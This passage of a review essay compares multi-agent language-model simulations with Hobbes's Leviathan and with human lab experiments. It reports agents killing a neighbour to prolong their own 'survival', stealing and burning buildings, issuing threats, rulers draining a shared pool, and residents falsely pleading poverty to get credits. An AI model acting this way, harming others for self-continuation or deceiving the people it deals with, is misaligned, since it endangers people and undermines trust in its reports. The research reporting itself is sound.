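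A short note at the top of the prompt had an even larger effect. In a related test with a lake that could not feed everyone, 91% of agents accepted their own removal after reading a note about communal duty, compared with 2.5% after a note about self-interest. A researcher could therefore get nearly opposite results from the same model by changing the note, as with the wording of the Leviathan prompts, so it is risky to say that the agents have any settled attitude to sacrifice.

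Rehm also tried a dictator, one agent who could enact laws without a vote and whom no law could remove. If the problem was that groups wouldn't vote for necessary removals, a dictator should have solved it. All 32 removal laws under dictators took effect, and 6 of 40 communities avoided starvation, compared with 1 of 40 under majority vote. That difference could be due to chance.

The six successes came from only two models, four of them from Qwen 3.5 122B. A group could succeed even if it exiled agents, because exile does not count as starvation. Qwen's runs ended with an average of 1.8 of the five agents remaining, though the lake could feed four.

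Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to comparing Hobbes's two forms of sovereign, the assembly and the single ruler. It gives some support to his preference for a single ruler, since the dictators acted where assemblies hesitated. But two changes that kept the vote worked better than dictatorship. When the models could reason at length before proposing and voting, 11 of 40 communities avoided starvation, mostly because more removal laws passed. When the treasury started with 100 units, 11 of 40 also avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Hesitation was only part of the problem, and a reserve of food made most of the hard choices unnecessary.

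### Who is willing to punish

Agents who write their own rules also seem reluctant to punish. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents voted for with rules that a search program had found in advance. One of their settings is a six-player public goods game. Each round, every player gets 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so each token contributed returns 1.5/6 = 0.25 to the player who gave it and 1.5 to the group. A player can also spend 1 token to take 3 from another player, such as one who contributed nothing.

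The search program found rules that told agents to contribute everything and to pay to punish those who didn't. In 30 runs across three settings, the agents never proposed such punishment themselves. They preferred minimum contributions and statements about fairness, though the paper's examples of their rules also include a 5% penalty for low contributions. On a stability measure that combines output, survival and harm, the public goods groups scored 0.376 with their own rules and 0.472 with the imposed ones.

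The imposed rules worked badly, however, when Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter and every contribution destroyed value. The rules still required full contributions, and groups under them scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that voted on rules and 0.513 for groups with no rules. The last figure is the most interesting for Hobbes's claim, because a law that had served a society well became worse than no law when circumstances changed.

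Imposed rules also vary widely in quality. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used the same kind of score in a small world where agents gather materials for building projects. The best rules they found by search scored 0.556. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and a set of rules that encouraged sabotage and hoarding scored 0.

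In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group with punishment and one without. According to Borah's summary, models built to reason at length tended to avoid costly punishment and more often lived off others' contributions. This lowered both their own earnings and the group's.

That seems to conflict with Rehm's finding that reasoning helped communities survive. Who pays for enforcement may explain the difference. In the public goods game, someone has to spend tokens on every punishment, and a careful reasoner may notice that it can save tokens by leaving this to others. In Rehm's fishery, the program enforces a law once it has passed, and no one has to pay for it. Hampton's problem of finding people to carry out the sovereign's orders therefore arises only in the public goods game.

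### Power, incentives and checks

The elected and imposed rulers in these experiments differ in several ways at once, so it would be premature to conclude that elected rulers help and imposed ones do harm.

| Ruler | How it holds office | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader in AgentElect | Wins a monthly vote | Propose quotas and report catches | Others can ignore it or replace it |
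| Boss in SovSim | The researcher appoints it for the whole run | Take last, up to $30 | The same limit as its workers |
| King in SovSim | The researcher appoints it for the whole run | Take everything that is left | Nothing |
| Dictator in GovSim-SelfGovern | The researcher appoints it for the whole run | Enact laws, including exile | The program's checks on valid laws |

Power explains much of the harm in SovSim. The king can destroy the pool whatever the peasants do, and the boss usually can't. Incentives matter too. Winning an election in AgentElect gives a leader no extra fish, whereas being king is valuable mainly because the king can take more than anyone else.

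Elections check rulers in AgentElect because voters can choose among candidates with different characters, and they mostly chose the generous ones. In SovSim, the four agents are the same model and differ only in the role described to them, so voters would have little basis for choosing one king over another. An election could help only if the prospect of losing the next one made a king take less, and nobody has tested whether these models respond that way.

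A ruler's character may matter as much as its powers or how it gains office. GPT-4o appears in both experiments. As an all-powerful king with no particular personality, it preserved the pool in all five runs. As a competitive leader without powers, it presided over a collapse in about a month. The two leaders differed in personality as well as power, so these results alone don't show that unlimited power is safe or that leadership without force is dangerous. Separating the causes would require testing the same characters in each kind of office, both elected and appointed.

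Hobbes's argument in chapter 20 counts against using the boss's success as a case for limited government. He says that anyone who wants to reduce the sovereign's power must submit to a power that can limit it, which would have to be greater still. In SovSim, the program is that greater power, because it blocks any attempt by a boss to take more than $30. It enforces the limit automatically and has no interests of its own. A human society would need people to do that job, and they would have to be strong enough to stop the ruler without taking his place.

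## Survival worlds that offer no act of submission, run on different models

In *Artificial Leviathan*, a robbed agent can only resist or concede, so the only lasting way to end a conflict is to become someone's subordinate. Five other simulations make language-model agents compete for food, credits or computer time without giving them a way to submit. Agents in some of these worlds can kill, steal or set fire to buildings, while in others they can only bargain or give. The published results include raids, gifts and lasting agreements, but no case of one agent coming to rule all the others.

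All five used newer models than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three of them ran several models under the same rules, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on the model.

### Killing a neighbour for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for resources on a grid. Their agents use energy every turn and die when it runs out. They can collect food, reproduce, send messages, give energy away, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but does not tell the agents to survive or pursue any other goal.

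In the harshest test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no food ever appears. An agent that stays put uses 1 unit a turn, so it lasts about 20 turns. If it kills its neighbour at once and takes the other 20 units, it lasts about 40 turns before it starves.

The researchers ran the test with an ordinary prompt and with the same prompt plus one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game." They report percentages but not the number of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages fit six trials exactly, so the table converts the percentages into trials out of six. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, made 0.333 ± 0.816 gifts per trial, which matches two gifts in one trial and none in the other five.

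| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in a "game" | Shared in a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of the ordinary trials and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. Even with six trials each, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% with the added sentence, but the sentence's effect is less certain. If it made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

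Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly held back when told it was playing a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often in the "game", which doesn't fit that explanation. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and neither did their smaller relatives GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so these models don't support the link Masumori and Ikegami draw between aggression and larger models.

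Another of their tests bears on fear of death, the passion Hobbes relied on to make people seek peace. Agents were told to fetch a treasure and warned that the route crossed poison that would soon kill them. GPT-4o always obeyed when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed to live a little longer in half of the energy trials. GPT-4o behaved more like a person in Hobbes's state of nature, since it tended to avoid death in both tests.

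Nobody submitted in the two-agent test, which is unsurprising. An attack kills immediately, so the victim has no chance to yield, and with no food to collect, a servant could offer only the energy its killer takes anyway. Submission was more feasible in the larger runs, in which up to 60 agents lived with renewable food for 1,000 turns. An agent could use messages to demand energy regularly from a neighbour in return for sparing it, but Masumori and Ikegami describe no such arrangement. GPT-4o agents shared often in these runs and attacked only occasionally, so desperation seems to have affected the behaviour of GPT-4o, at least.

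### More aggression where food is plentiful

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a similar grid world with a different result. Twenty agents, all running on one DeepSeek model, begin with 50 units of energy and live for at most 100 turns. They can reproduce, give energy to a neighbour or take it by force. They can also leave notes that others can read and edit, and these stay on the grid after the writer dies. Claude models then labelled the logs for behaviour such as sharing and aggression.

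Agents gave energy away under all eight sets of conditions, and attacks were rare. But groups were most aggressive in the runs with abundant food, which also had the most fights over territory and the most displays of dominance. One agent announced that it had taken 20 units from another and was "Continuing to assert dominance in the area."

The abundant runs also differed from the main ones in memory and food layout. Their agents could see the last 20 turns instead of one. The longer memory alone can't explain the aggression, because groups were less aggressive in another set of runs that combined it with scarce food. The layout is harder to rule out. Scarce food lay in patches, while abundant food was spread evenly over the grid. Agents with abundant food had 68% of their dealings within their own group, about a quarter less than in the main runs. They may have fought more because they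 met more outsiders, which would be closer to Hobbes's distrust than to his competition for gain.

The result also depends on how one counts. In the labels for individual agents, aggression was highest, at 0.12 per agent, in runs where food was scarce and agents could write notes but not read anyone's. Sharing was also lowest in those runs. With abundant food, aggression was 0.093 per agent. Losing a common written record may therefore have disrupted the peace as much as any change in the food supply.

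Agents in this world can end a quarrel by moving out of each other's reach, which agents in *Artificial Leviathan* cannot do. In one run, being11 took energy from being14 several times. Being14 took some back and warned that it would defend itself. Being11 wrote a note recording the thefts, then walked north "to find resources and avoid conflict." Being14 kept watching it, and neither submitted.

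Some agents did claim authority. Late in one run, at turn 2603, an agent wrote a note ordering everyone to report to a certain square and threatening "decisive action" against those who stayed away. Over the next hundred turns, other notes urged agents to ignore such mandates and cooperate freely. At turn 2790, another note demanded obedience and threatened destruction. No agent lives longer than 100 turns, so whoever wrote the first order was dead by then. Hobbes wanted rules of succession so that the claim to rule would outlast the ruler. The claim did so here, but there was little power to inherit, because all agents could take energy and a would-be ruler could do no more than that to the disobedient.

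The agents' characters came partly from the prompt, as in the Leviathan experiment. In most runs, each agent's personality traits included a numerical score for dominance. The designers added that trait and one for honesty and humility because they expected language models to be too cooperative otherwise.

### Sharing depends on the goal

Hansen and colleagues varied scarcity and goals separately. In their Energy Society, five agents running on small models from three developers lose energy for every token they generate and regain it by answering exam questions. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down until it receives donated energy. The researchers told agents in some groups to maximise their own energy and agents in others to maximise the group's total.

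Competing agents never donated in the main runs, although two of the five always ran out of energy. Agents with the shared goal donated often. The most generous, running on Google's Gemma 4, used 29% of its actions to donate. Nearly all gifts went to the two largest models, which used more energy than they earned and soon needed rescuing again. Some donors shut down too because they had given energy away. No agent in these groups earned as much energy as it used.

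Hansen and colleagues then made energy harder to earn by halving the number of questions available. Competing agents still donated nothing. Among agents with the shared goal, donations made up about 12% of an agent's actions on average, compared with 11% before. The one sentence about the goal therefore affected donations far more than scarcity did.

Agents could also spend 10 energy to sabotage a question, so that nobody could earn anything from it. One agent did this four times, and the others never did. This is weak evidence that the agents are peaceful, because sabotage brings in no energy and an agent maximising its own energy has no reason to choose it. An option to rob other agents would have been a better test.

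### Lasting agreements over one machine

In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents compete for time on the one computer they all need to run anything. Each has 25 minutes to rebuild a different program. Before each round, every agent says which place in the queue it wants, for how long, and how many of its 1,000 credits it will pay. The agents can give reasons and bargain in private. Each then submits a ballot with its preferred order, and a scheduler uses the ballots to allocate time. After the deadline, every agent starts a new task.

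Agents can't steal time or attack anyone, but they can make promises and rules, some of which lasted beyond the round in which they arose. One was a rule for breaking ties. An agent working among tasks 58, 59 and 60 noticed support for serving them in numerical order, apparently even from task 60's agent, which would go last. It adopted the order as a convention because every agent could work it out without further discussion. Another agent later cited "the board's established tie-break of ascending task ID" and placed itself third.

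Hobbes addresses this situation in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, where he says that when people can neither divide a thing nor use it together, they should either draw lots for it or take turns and draw lots for the first turn. Task numbers work much like a lottery here because they are unrelated to a task's urgency or value. Some pairs of agents also agreed to take turns for the rest of a task.

Some agents kept their promises even when breaking them would have gotten them a better place. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Hobbes's answer to the fool may explain why keeping promises can work among five agents that meet repeatedly, since a known cheat would have trouble finding partners. Agents running on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, made reciprocal deals in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%, but did neither when they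 could not remember earlier rounds.

However, the agreements gave way to bidding wars late in some runs. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the agreements helped the group finish more work. Two agents that take turns at the front of the queue may just be keeping the others out.

How often agents made deals and formed coalitions depended heavily on the model they ran on. Agents running on Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 made reciprocal deals in 13% to 21% of rounds and formed coalitions in 10% to 27%. Those running on Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b formed no coalitions, and of these only gpt-oss-120b made any reciprocal deals, in 4% of rounds. Agents on these four models mostly relied on standard scheduling rules, such as serving the shortest job first. A researcher who tested only one of these weaker models could easily conclude that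 language-model agents don't make social contracts.

Wealth did not lead to lasting power either. One GLM-5.3 agent that started with 500 extra credits won first place in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its money left, but in 11% once it had less than a third. It still won 34% of rounds overall, above the equal share of 20% if all five agents took part. In *Artificial Leviathan*, by contrast, an early winner can keep its subordinates without spending anything.

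### Five towns under the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared models over a much longer period, running five copies of a simulated town with ten residents each for 15 days. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each controlled the residents of one town, and a mixture of the four controlled those of the fifth. The residents had the same names, jobs and starting money in every town.

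Residents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Residents start with three and can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on which residents deserve a grant. They can also beg, trade favours or steal up to 10 credits at a time. They can punch people and set buildings on fire too. The prompt labels violence and theft as crimes but lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy a resident's need for influence.

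No resident can make another its subordinate, but the town could create a ruler by law. Anyone may propose a change to the constitution, and it passes if 70% of residents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes. A separate program then carries out the change. The residents could therefore found what Hobbes calls a commonwealth by institution, with the program enforcing what they agree.

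Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report one representative run for each. The overall pattern was the same across runs, but the exact numbers varied. The crime totals for the four single-model towns come from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, and the total for the mixed town comes from Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by resident.

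| Town | Deaths | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Inequality of credits (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 683 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 183 | 0 | No survivors |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 2 | 0 | No survivors |
| Mixed | 7 | 237 | 15 | 0.59 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and 0 means everyone has the same amount. The mixed town's 237 crimes include at least one threat, though the other totals should exclude threats. *Research simulation*, from heise, puts that town's total above 350, so the exact number is uncertain.

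More crime did not mean more deaths. Crime made up 5.3% of actions in the Gemini town, where everyone survived, and 4.6% in the Grok town, where everyone died. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime but died out within about a week because, according to Angelo, the agents forgot to prioritise their own survival. Residents die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill. A town survives if its members keep recharging, however badly they treat one another, though theft can kill indirectly by leaving a victim unable to pay to recharge.

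The residents of the Gemini town stole, fought and set fires throughout the 15 days, but they all stayed alive and kept voting on laws. Their conflict was closer to Hobbes's state of war than to peace, so it is puzzling that it did not drive them to accept a ruler. Perhaps it did too little harm, since a burning building is usable again after four hours.

Residents of the Claude town legislated on matters such as a tax on inactivity and a requirement that public claims be testable. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. That figure probably overstates their agreement, because a proposal passes automatically with the sixth vote in favour. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting seems to have stopped once a proposal had enough support, and up to three opponents of a proposal may not have voted.

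The Grok residents also approved most of the few proposals they voted on. According to heise, nobody there obeyed the laws, which fits Hobbes's warning about covenants without a sword. But the Claude residents committed no crimes under the same initial rules and with no stronger police, so enforcement can't explain the difference between the two towns.

The Claude town had no recorded crime, but its residents still cheated one another out of the money they needed to live. Akkil and colleagues checked statements against payment records and confirmed 18 cases of residents there pleading poverty while they still had credits, more confirmed deception than in any other town. The count somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five cases, and the Grok town, which had four confirmed cases, lasted only four days.

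### Wealth without a ruler

The nearest thing to concentrated power was in the mixed town, and its Gini of 0.59 makes it look milder than it was. Three residents survived. With the usual formula, if they hold shares a ≤ b ≤ c of all credits, the Gini is

G = (2b + 4c − 2) / 3.

Setting G to 0.59 gives b + 2c = 1.885. The richest survivor's share, c, is then about 0.88 if the poorest has nothing and about 0.92 if the two poorer survivors have equal amounts, so one survivor held around nine-tenths of the money. The Claude town's G of 0.48 among ten residents does not imply such extreme concentration.

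The richest resident could pay the others for favours or refuse to help them recharge, but its wealth gave it no authority over them. It also couldn't pass laws alone, because with three residents left, the 70% threshold required all three votes. Akkil and colleagues describe no attempt to give one resident power over the rest.

The survivors tried to increase their numbers. They approved a proposal for a new resident called Lux, wrote a protocol for welcoming it and published a letter addressed to it. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared, even though the simulated state had a program to carry out its laws.

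### How the same models behave in mixed company

In the mixed town, two agents ran on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. Two of the Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations.

| Model | Share of actions that were violations, own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
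| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's rate fell by about 90%, which Akkil and colleagues attribute to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. Less retaliation may be part of the explanation, since a Grok agent has more occasions to fight when its neighbours hit back than when they mostly don't. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first evening and Anchor hit back within the minute. Anchor later threatened Flora for stealing from it.

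The comparison is imperfect because the three Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten jobs, and instructions differ by job. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can, while Lovely, the community anchor, is told to build traditions. Only the Grok town's average includes both kinds of role.

The model also doesn't determine everything about an agent. Among the Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora's violation rate was 7.8%, Mira's was 3.1% and Anchor's was only 0.6%, even though Anchor's job description recommends physical confrontations. Something in the agents' histories, or in how the model interpreted their jobs, made Flora thirteen times as likely as Anchor to break the rules.

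Conflict can draw in a peaceful resident, as it did Kade, one of the two Claude agents. Flora set Kade's home and the library on fire twice each. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. In the all-Claude town, the resident with the same name and job never broke the rules. Kade's response is easier to understand as retaliation than as anticipation in Hobbes's sense, because it came after the attacks and then stopped. It also had no lasting effect on who was in charge, since stealing from Flora didn't make Flora obey.

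### Separating the models from the rules

The five simulations differ too much for a direct comparison of their crime or sharing rates. The available actions alone can change these rates. Leviathan agents choosing at random would rob on 25% of their turns. Emergence World residents have more than 120 tools, three of which are crimes, so choosing at random would give a crime rate of about 2.5%. By the earlier estimate, independent Leviathan agents robbed on 62% of their turns, about 2.5 times the random rate. The Gemini residents' crime rate of 5.3% is about twice the random rate for Emergence World. The gap between 62% and 5.3% is therefore partly due to the different sets of actions, though the calculation is rough because many tools work only in certain places.

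| World | Ways to use force | How a victim can respond | What could support lasting authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Leviathan | Rob | Resist or concede | Permanent concessions, enforced by the program |
| Sugarscape-style world | Kill | None once attacked | Only promises |
| TerraLingua | Take energy | Take it back or walk away | Written orders |
| Energy Society | None | Not needed | Only the power to revive others |
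| SCARCE | None | Not needed | Promises and shared conventions |
| Emergence World | Steal, punch, burn | Retaliate, complain or propose a law | Laws passed by 70% |

A single ruler emerged only where the program made submission permanent. That fits the argument that permanence explains much of the result in *Artificial Leviathan*, but it doesn't show that agents would reject a ruler elsewhere. In most of these worlds, obeying another agent would have given a weak agent little protection. Emergence World is the best test because its residents could have voted to create a ruler, but they began with a working legislature, so they needed a ruler less than people in a state of nature would.

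The model's influence is clearest where the rules stay fixed. Within the Sugarscape-style test, SCARCE and Emergence World, changing the model changed whether agents attacked, made alliances or survived. Results from different worlds also partly agree. Claude models never attacked in the two-agent test and committed no crimes in their own town, while Gemini models attacked in half of the ordinary trials and their town had the most crime. The same ranking under two unrelated sets of rules is better evidence of a difference between these model families than either result alone.

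The two studies don't prove that each model family has a fixed character. They used different versions of the models, and changing the persona format alone can alter how often Claude and Gemini models cooperate. OpenAI's models hardly show a family tendency, since GPT-4o usually killed its starving neighbour and GPT-4.1 never did. The Emergence World comparison is also imperfect because its prompt names the model behind each resident, so the text differed between towns, and because the Grok version it used doesn't reason before answering. The ten residents of a town also influence one another, so each town is closer to one observation than to ten.

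None of these studies reran *Artificial Leviathan* on a newer model, so a newer model's response to the Leviathan prompt is unknown and could differ a great deal from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Suppose a model ignored the talk of glory and robbed only under the prompt's instruction to do so when its food fell below 1 unit. With the original land and food, and harvests spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, an agent that farms every day has less than a 1% chance of ever falling below that level. In about 94% of societies, none of the nine agents would ever have a reason to rob, and all of them would still be farming independently when the experiment ended.

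## Comparison with people, and with what the models have read

Economists have also run laboratory experiments in which people can work or steal, and these offer a standard for judging how human the agents' behaviour is. At least one result matches closely, though people and agents arrive at it for largely unrelated reasons.

### People who could produce or steal

Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, had groups of ten undergraduates play 30 rounds for cash. In each round, every player chose to be a producer or a predator. Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them, while predators got their goods by taking them. The instructions called predators "Type A" and producers "Type B", and used no words for theft or government.

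The players would earn the most as a group by keeping the peace, but each could gain by breaking it. If everyone produced and nobody spent time on defence, each player would earn $6 a round, but a single predator would earn $54 and leave the nine producers with nothing. Duffy and Kim calculated that self-interested players would settle at seven predators and three producers, with the producers spending 70% of their time on defence. Each predator would then earn $0.60 a round and each producer $0.41.

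In three of the six sessions, an eleventh player acted as the government. This player set the share of time that every producer had to spend on defence, announced it before the others chose their roles, and earned the same as a producer. At 70%, a lone predator earns $2.26, still more than the $1.80 it would earn by producing. At 80%, it earns $0.93, less than the $1.20 it would earn by producing, so everyone should choose to produce.

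The table shows averages for the last ten rounds. The earnings are calculated from Duffy and Kim's efficiency figures.

| | No government | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Predators out of ten players | 7.47 | 0.57 |
| Producers' time spent on defence | 56% | 79% |
| Earnings per player per round | about $0.59 | about $1.16 |

Over all 30 rounds the gain was smaller, partly because the governments took around ten rounds to discover that 80% worked. Players with a government earned about 27% more, excluding the $5 that everyone got for showing up. In one session without a government, producers defended so little that in two rounds all ten players chose to prey and nobody produced anything.

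In Duffy and Kim's experiment with people, predation was 92% lower with a government than without one. In *Artificial Leviathan*, robbery fell by 90.5% after one agent came to rule the rest. But Duffy and Kim's governments reduced predation by making it unprofitable, and it returned as soon as they stopped. Several governments lowered the defence level from 80% to 70%, hoping that everyone would keep producing and earn more, but between four and eight of the ten players then chose to prey. The Leviathan agents, by contrast, seldom robbed one another under a ruler that had no way to punish them. The starting points also differed, with about 75% of the human players preying without a government and robberies making up 39% of the agents' actions before convergence.

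Duffy and Kim suggest a follow-up in which the government only recommends a level of defence. This would be a good human counterpart to the Leviathan ruler and to the elected fishing leaders whose policies nobody enforced. It would show whether people need a government mainly to coordinate them, in which case they would still produce, or need its force, in which case they would go back to preying.

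The human players could not submit to anyone, so the experiment tests what a ruler does rather than how one arises. In Powell and Wilson's "Hobbesian jungles" experiment, people could produce, steal and vote on a contract against theft. The vote, which the Leviathan agents do not have, makes that experiment closer to Hobbes's commonwealth by institution.

The Leviathan agents can't join forces either, and *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) gives some idea of what might change if they could. Its participants could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. In the main version, they could also form groups and pool their resources, as Nozick imagined people doing before there was a state. Groups did not make them more cooperative, and may have made conflict worse. So the Leviathan agents might not have found peace without a ruler even if the program had let them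 form alliances.

### Bosses and kings who play once

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, designed the laboratory game that SovSim adapted. It has the same $120 pool and payoffs, but its four players are people and play only once. If nobody takes anything, each player gets $30. If all four take the $30 limit, each gets $10.

One version has a king with the same powers as in SovSim. For every $3 he takes, he gains $1 but loses 75 cents from his share of the remainder, so he nets 25 cents, while the peasants lose $2.25 between them. A king who cares only about money takes the whole pool, since there is no later round in which doing so could hurt him. If he leaves anything, he must have some other motive, such as fairness.

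In Borah's version the pool regrows, so even a purely selfish king has a reason to leave some of it. A human king who left half of the pool would be giving up money, while a language-model king who did the same might be letting the pool regrow in order to take more later.

The better comparison is with SovSim's last round, when a king has no reason to save anything for later rounds. GPT-4o's kings took about $75 in that round, which was about nine-tenths of what was left if the peasants took their usual $12 each. GPT-4o-mini's kings behaved from the start as if there were only one round. In a single round, the four players together earn between $40, if they empty the pool, and $120, if they leave it alone. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents with a king earned $42 on average before the pool collapsed.

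Cox and colleagues also paired each pool game with one in which players create the surplus themselves. Each player starts with $10, and every dollar contributed to a common fund becomes $3. The king can then take what the peasants' contributions produced. Both games offer the same final payoffs, so theories in which people care only about how much each player ends up with predict the same choices in both. A theory of reciprocity predicts a difference, because it counts contributing to the fund, but not leaving a pool alone, as generous. SovSim includes only the pool game. Adding the other would show whether a language-model king treats money that peasants contributed differently from money they left in the pool.

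| Experiment | Players | Length | Stakes | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Kim | 10 people, plus a government in half of the sessions | 30 rounds | Cash, $29 to $35 per person on average | Produce, defend or prey |
| Artificial Leviathan | 9 agents | 21 days to one ruler in the plotted run | Simulated food, land and rank | Farm, trade, donate, rob, resist or concede |
| Cox and colleagues | 4 people | 1 round | $0 to $40 per person | Take from a pool, or contribute to a fund |
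| SovSim | 4 agents | Up to 12 rounds | Simulated dollars | Take from a pool |

The difference in stakes is hard to remove. A student who preys on others keeps the money, whereas food matters to an agent only because of its prompt.

### What a Hobbesian path might be copied from

If a society of language-model agents matched a human one in every measured respect, the agents might be responding to their situation as people do, or the model might have recognised the situation and produced what usually happens next. Language models have learned from text that includes *Leviathan*, centuries of commentary on it, and many textbook accounts of the state of nature. The Leviathan prompt is easy to recognise because it combines glory, distrust and self-preservation and contains the word "commonwealth".

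Recall can't be the whole explanation for the Leviathan result, because agents that toss coins, and so have no text to recall, also come under one ruler. The runs at a top-p of 0.5, in which nobody conceded, are also evidence against simple recitation, since a model retelling Hobbes's story should have reached the part where people submit. The prompt may not have triggered recall of the story, or its advice against conceding may have outweighed the story's influence.

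The objection is more serious for the violence at the beginning and the calm at the end. In Hobbes, people without a ruler fight, and subjects keep the peace. A model trained on his work could reproduce both behaviours from memory without weighing the gains and losses from robbery.

People can remember theories too. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) cites research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. Duffy and Kim's neutral labels gave their students fewer cues, though some may still have recognised the problem.

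### The 2025 dispute over conventions

Barrie and Törnberg were criticising a naming game, a simpler experiment than *Artificial Leviathan*. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who designed the game, defend it in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* as evidence that groups of language-model agents can develop conventions of their own. A program pairs agents at random, and each agent picks a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Agents see only their own recent history, yet the whole population usually settles on one word.

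Barrie and Törnberg first object that the program itself produces part of the result. After a match, it cuts an agent's list of words down to the one that matched, so the agent uses that word again.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage, meaning that a model's training text already contains the result it is supposed to discover. They showed the rules to 14 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and asked each one ten times what the setup resembled, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. They conclude that an observer can't tell a convention that emerges among the agents from one that the agents reproduce from their training text.

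Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that cutting down the list is a standard part of the naming game and helps only the two agents who have just matched. Different pairs match on different words, so the population would remain divided if each agent stuck to its first success. The researchers also asked the models whether they were playing against one person or a population. Every model answered in all five attempts that it had a single opponent, so the models were not following a plan for the whole group.

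They also point to results that agents would not produce by repeating a memorised ending. A small minority of agents that always used another word could overturn an established convention. Populations running on Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned a convention without such a minority. Populations also favoured certain words even when the agents showed no preference in isolation.

The reply rebuts the claim that the models were reproducing a known outcome. It is weaker against the claim that they had learned the individual rule, to repeat what works, from descriptions of such games. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might infer this rule from its training text, and don't consider that a problem.

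The later paper *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) helps distinguish the individual rule from the collective result. It replaces each agent with a table of its probabilities of choosing each word after each possible recent history. Simulations with these tables closely reproduce those with the models themselves. The tables contain no text about conventions, so the population's behavior must come from the interaction. But leakage could still explain the probabilities themselves.

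A similar table would help with *Artificial Leviathan*. An experimenter could measure how often the model that replaces GPT-3.5 Turbo concedes after zero, one, two or more defeats, and then simulate the society using only those rates.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a further explanation that neither side had emphasised. In his naming game, 24 agents choose among ten names, normally listed in the same order for everyone. When he gave each agent its own random order, seven of the eight models he tested still converged every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. He concludes that agents coordinate partly because copies of one model start with the same preferences among the names. Unlike strangers in a laboratory, the nine Leviathan agents have this advantage, because they all run on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

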